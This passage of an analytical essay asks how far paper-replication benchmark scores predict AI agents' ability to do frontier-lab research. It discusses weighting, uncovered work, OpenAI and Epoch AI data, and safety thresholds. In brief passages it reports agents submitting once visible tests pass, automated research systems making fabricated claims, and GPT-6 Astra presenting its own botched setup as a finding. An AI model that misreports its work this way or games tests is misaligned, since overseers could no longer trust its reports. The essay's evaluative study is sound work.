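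Extending the inference from published research to a lab's own work also requires that the lab's work consist of the same kinds of task, in proportions that someone can estimate, and that a success mean the same thing there. This is the weakest part of the inference, because outsiders have no list of a lab's tasks to sample from. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted the problem in 2024 in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, observing that evaluation builders had picked tasks piecemeal, based on what intuitively seemed relevant to AI research.

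A score is also weaker evidence about a lab's work because the lab probably wouldn't use the agent that the benchmark tested. Labs have unreleased models and scaffolds built for their own systems, and on CORE-Bench, a new scaffold and some grading fixes nearly doubled one model's score.

### Correcting the mix of papers

A benchmark score is a weighted average. Suppose the tasks fall into several kinds, kind k makes up a share wₖ of the benchmark, and the agent succeeds on a share sₖ of the tasks of that kind. Then

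score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

To estimate the agent's success on a different body of work, keep the success rates and replace each weight with that kind's share of the other work. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that their venue shares allow this for NeurIPS 2025. Of every 100 papers they verified, 33 belonged in the Run tier, 44 in Retrain and 13 in Reimplement, while the benchmark has the three tiers in nearly equal numbers. DeepSeek reproduced 14 of 34, 9 of 33 and 4 of 33 papers in these tiers, so its rate for the conference's own mix would be

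(33 × 14/34 + 44 × 9/33 + 13 × 4/33) / 90 = 27.2 / 90 ≈ 30%

DeepSeek's raw rate of 27% was slightly too low because the benchmark over-represents papers without code, on which DeepSeek did worst. Correcting for this also raises Muse Spark 1.2's rate from 23% to 25%.

The correction is worth making, but chance affects the estimate more. With only 33 or 34 papers in each tier, the 95% confidence interval around the 30% runs from about 20% to 40%, and that doesn't account for the preference for papers that are cheap to replicate.

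Whatever weights a reader picks, the result falls between 12% and 41%, DeepSeek's success rates in its worst and best tiers. If a lab had a kind of work on which DeepSeek would succeed 80% of the time, or never, the result wouldn't reflect it, because the benchmark has no success rates for kinds of work that its builders didn't sample.

In RECLAIM, about 5% of the verified papers were blocked, mostly for lack of data, so no agent attempted them. Counting them all as failures lowers the estimate for empirical papers to 28.6%, and counting them all as successes raises it to 33.9%. The lower figure is clearly better here, since an agent can't rerun an experiment without its data, but it is seldom so obvious how to count untested work in a lab.

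### Work that no task covers

Let u be the share of a lab's work that has no counterpart in the benchmark, r the agent's success rate on the rest, and m its unknown success rate on the missing work. Then

overall success = (1 − u)r + um

Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, overall success lies between (1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u.

For example, if r = 30% and 60% of a lab's work has no counterpart, overall success would lie between 0.4 × 30% = 12% and 12% + 60% = 72%. The 60% is an invented figure, and applying the 30% to a lab requires all the assumptions made so far.

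The width of that range is always u. Adding a thousand more papers would make the estimate of r very precise but leave the range 60 points wide. To narrow it to 20 points, a builder would need tasks that cover 80% of the lab's work.

Nobody has published a value for u, and it depends on the unit used to measure work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, found that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Agents therefore did about three quarters of the work measured by running time, but few people would conclude that they did three quarters of the research. A researcher might spend only one hour of a 40-hour week, or 2.5%, choosing the next experiment, yet that choice may determine whether the rest of the week's work is useful.

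The weighted average also treats tasks as separate, whereas a research project needs all its parts to work. OpenAI describes a process in which failure at any step can limit the whole process. Suppose a project has six steps, and an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first five and 30% of the time at the sixth. Its average success rate is 80%, but if the steps are independent, its chance of completing all six is 0.9⁵ × 0.3, or about 18%. A benchmark that covers only the five easier steps would make the agent look almost ready to work alone.

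### What the work consists of

Several groups have tried to list what AI researchers do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and making datasets), running them, and analysing the results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI made its own list because O*NET, the database economists use to break American jobs down into tasks, is too broad to be useful here. Its entry for the closest job begins with analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software".

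The table compares six kinds of lab work with paper tasks. Its descriptions of lab work draw on these lists, but the comparison and the last column are an interpretation.

| Kind of work | What a lab needs | Closest part of a paper task | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing a described method | Code that works inside a large existing system | Code that works by itself | Large |
| Choosing what to try | A few ideas picked from many, with limited compute | Settings that the paper leaves out | Small |
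| Running large training jobs | Someone to watch runs in progress, repair them and keep the cluster busy | One small experiment | Small |
| Building data | New training and test data | Preparing a public dataset | Small |
| Maintaining shared code | Changes that colleagues can rely on for months | Repairing old code that nobody will use afterwards | Moderate |
| Deciding when to stop | Giving up an idea or a run without knowing what was possible | Stopping near a known target | Small |

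A replication score is most informative about the ability to implement a described method. Chan and colleagues note that existing evaluations mostly cover software engineering. They call for more evaluations of other work, such as generating and selecting ideas.

Paper replication tasks involve little choice of experiments, because the authors have already chosen them. Choosing experiments may matter more as agents take over the coding. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a scenario with 900 times as much research labour, in which each employee had 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast. Forethought concluded from the interviews that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even then. If so, a lab gains more from an agent that can tell which experiments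 are worth the compute than from one that can implement any experiment.

Models may already have some skill at judging research ideas, which replication tasks would not reveal. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

Large training jobs differ from paper tasks in size and in how people supervise them. A frontier run can use several hundred thousand times RECLAIM's largest grant. Chan and colleagues wrote in March that people who monitor such runs rely on rules of thumb and intervene as problems appear, and that data on how well AI systems help with this were limited.

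Deciding when to stop seems to be the one kind of judgement that paper tasks exercise, since every agent has to end its own attempt. Agents have been bad at it even when given a target. Salunkhe and colleagues report early stopping in their own benchmark and also cite MirrorCode, which asks agents to rebuild whole programs by observing how they behave. In MirrorCode, 97.4% of runs ended before the agent had used half its token budget, and agents tended to submit as soon as the visible tests passed. Even an agent that is very good at noticing when it has reached a target such as 79.42% might be unable to judge whether another week of work would rescue a new idea.

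### Whether the missing work is harder

Figures from OpenAI suggest that it is unsafe to assume agents do worse on work the benchmark leaves out. In the illustration, that assumption would narrow the range from 12–72% to 12–30%.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, agents needed no human help to finish 79% of researchers' tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Paper tasks include little of either kind of work. A replication score might well understate what agents can do if all the work it leaves out were like monitoring, and might overstate it if all that work were like writing serving code.

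These rates can't go directly into the formula for m, because they come from OpenAI's own agents, not DeepSeek, and "success" means something different from matching a published number. For its September report, OpenAI had a language model classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and presumably hand over the monitoring jobs they expect an agent to manage.

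The lower figure, 25%, counts only tasks that agents finished without help, so the other 75% must include some that an agent completed after a person stepped in. The news article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) makes the result sound worse than it is by reporting that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks.

In the September report, OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the tokens that its researchers' coding agents produced. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the tokens.

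Those token shares show what researchers delegate, and a plan takes far fewer tokens to write than a program, so the shares shouldn't be used to weight the different parts of lab work. Still, they suggest that researchers make many of the decisions themselves. OpenAI says that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

### Errors in both directions

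Even for work that a benchmark does cover, the score can be too high or too low.

A replication score can overstate how well an AI system would do research in a frontier lab, because a paper task has a clear goal and a known answer. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to lack ambiguous objectives, longer time horizons, coordination across projects and messier feedback. They conclude that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

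Some evidence comes from systems that attempt whole research projects and write up the results. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MLReplicate, a study of 45 manuscripts from six such systems. An automated review accepted ten, but 59% of the human reviews of those ten found fabricated or unsupported claims. The errors were harder to catch because there was no published number to compare the results with. Model judges were also unreliable. For another system, the share of papers rated as good as the human original ranged from 14% to 82% depending on which model judged them.

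Scores can be too low because a benchmark agent can't ask a person for help. In OpenAI's data for the six months to September, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Similar help might have allowed some of the RECLAIM runs that failed on a missing detail to succeed. Faulty targets may also account for some of the 76 near misses.

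A lab can also try more than once. Salunkhe and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per paper, at an average cost of $12.21. If every attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, three attempts would give

1 − 0.73³ ≈ 61%

This is too optimistic, because some papers are hard on every attempt. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise the successful one. That is easy with a published result to compare against, but with a new idea, the researcher may not know which of three conflicting attempts is right.

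Which error matters more depends on the question. If the question is whether an agent could do research with no people involved, the clear goal and known answer distort the score more, and it is probably too high. The lack of help probably matters more when estimating how much faster a team of researchers would work with the agent, and the score may well be too low. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this speedup separately, by comparing people, agents and mixed teams on the same tasks.

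### A test on an organisation's own tasks

Epoch AI tested models more directly, on its own work. In February, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks over to AI, which failed all of them. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the group then gave six models a larger test of 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results. The graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that handing over the task was fine. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of rubric items. Hong and colleagues call this a failed task, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. They also warn against reading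 the score as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met mostly the easier criteria.

Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A published result might have alerted it to the fault.

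The November round added newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

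Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, but they are 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own tasks. There are so few of these tasks that one or two could account for much of the gap. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution when predicting performance in a particular workplace from a benchmark score. An index of many benchmarks should predict that performance better than a replication score alone.

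Epoch AI is not a frontier lab, and its staff write about large training runs without conducting them. Its test therefore can't be used to estimate the missing success rate m for a company such as OpenAI. It does cover planning a project and deciding what the results mean, which paper tasks mostly leave out. The task set also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. As with other benchmarks that drop solved tasks, scores could stay flat even when models have improved.

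A frontier lab could make replication tasks from its own work. It would have the task list, the standards and people who know what a good result looks like. Outsiders would then have to trust the lab's grading, or persuade it to let someone else check a sample.

### How labs use replication scores

OpenAI has reported PaperBench scores in the system cards of several GPT-5 models, mostly to compare each model with earlier ones. Chan and colleagues include paper replication in the first of their 14 proposed metrics and treat it as a leading indicator, a sign of what agents could do before companies have them do it.

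Comparing models requires weaker assumptions than interpreting a single score. Suppose a new model does 20 points better than the old one on the covered work, and no worse on the rest. If u is the share of work not covered, the new model's overall success rate is at least (1 − u) × 20 points higher, or 8 points if u is 60%. The reader learns the direction and minimum size of the change, but not either model's overall success rate. This reasoning fails if the company trained the new model on replication tasks.

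Readers also see only the scores that companies decide to publish. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results voluntarily, for marketing and recruiting, and warn that they could omit weak results or report them selectively.

Companies have based their larger claims about automation on data about their own work. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As evidence, it presented data on agent use, the number of experiments and success on researchers' own tasks, but no replication benchmark. The November figures are of the same kind. EconoTimes reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks,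 up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability.

Anthropic has published a different kind of figure. According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens its numbers as the checks take shape*, the company said in September that Claude leads 26% of its AI research. On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, "leads" is the fourth level, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. If Anthropic means something similar, 26% of its research involves a good deal of automation, but with people still in charge.

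These measures are taken inside the lab, so they don't require an inference from papers to lab work. But the company picks the tasks, grades the results and decides what to release. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, whereas anyone with the money can run a replication benchmark on any available model. The two are best read together. If a model made large gains on PaperBench while its success on researchers' own tasks stayed flat, that would suggest the benchmark had stopped tracking useful work.

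Neither kind of number yet triggers a decision by itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues give no clear cut-off for excessive automation, and that Anthropic has proposed no thresholds at which its published metrics would lead to limits. Anyone adding a replication score to a safety framework would therefore have to choose the cut-off too, and with a u of 60%, almost any choice would be hard to defend. A low cut-off that leads to closer testing seems more reasonable than a high one meant to show that an agent is safe to leave alone.

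### Whether papers matter to labs

In August 2026, 机器之心 reported on a dispute that raised a more basic doubt. The headline translates roughly as "OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more", but the article opens with a more cautious question, whether people at frontier labs hardly read papers now. According to the article, the dispute began with an ICLR paper whose results looked too good to explain. After other users looked into how the authors got those results, an OpenAI researcher, whom the article does not name, dismissed the three top machine learning conferences as full of exaggeration and fabrication.

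The claim that lab staff ignore conference papers comes from one researcher, who made it during an online argument, and a news outlet repeated it. It may be accurate about that researcher's own team but wrong about other teams. If it were true of lab staff generally, a benchmark made from such papers might seem irrelevant to them.

机器之心 finds the attitude understandable, since OpenAI staff have more compute, quicker results and many unpublished internal findings. But it also notes that labs still rely on conference papers when they hire. One commenter accuses company researchers of pulling up the ladder behind them, because they recruit from universities and build on open academic work, then call it mostly a scam.

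When labs hire, they treat papers as evidence of a person's skill, which is different from using the findings. Some staff also appear to use outside work. OpenAI employees built PaperBench from ICML papers, and OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list published by Epoch AI. That list includes analyzing external work as one of a lab's tasks.

The complaint was also about trust, and SAI's audit of the ICML orals gives it some support, at least on exaggeration and missing evidence. But replicating a paper that overstates its results can still require the same coding, debugging and analysis that a lab needs. Even if lab staff read every paper, they might spend most of their time on work that no paper describes. Their reading habits are therefore weak evidence of whether replication scores carry over to labs.

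A more useful number would be the share of a lab's experiments that start from a published method. Labs could estimate it by asking researchers about a random sample of recent runs. Replication scores would bear directly on a large part of the work if the share were 40%, but would matter only as a test of general skills if it were 2%. In the second case, a builder might do better to base tasks on the lab's other experiments.
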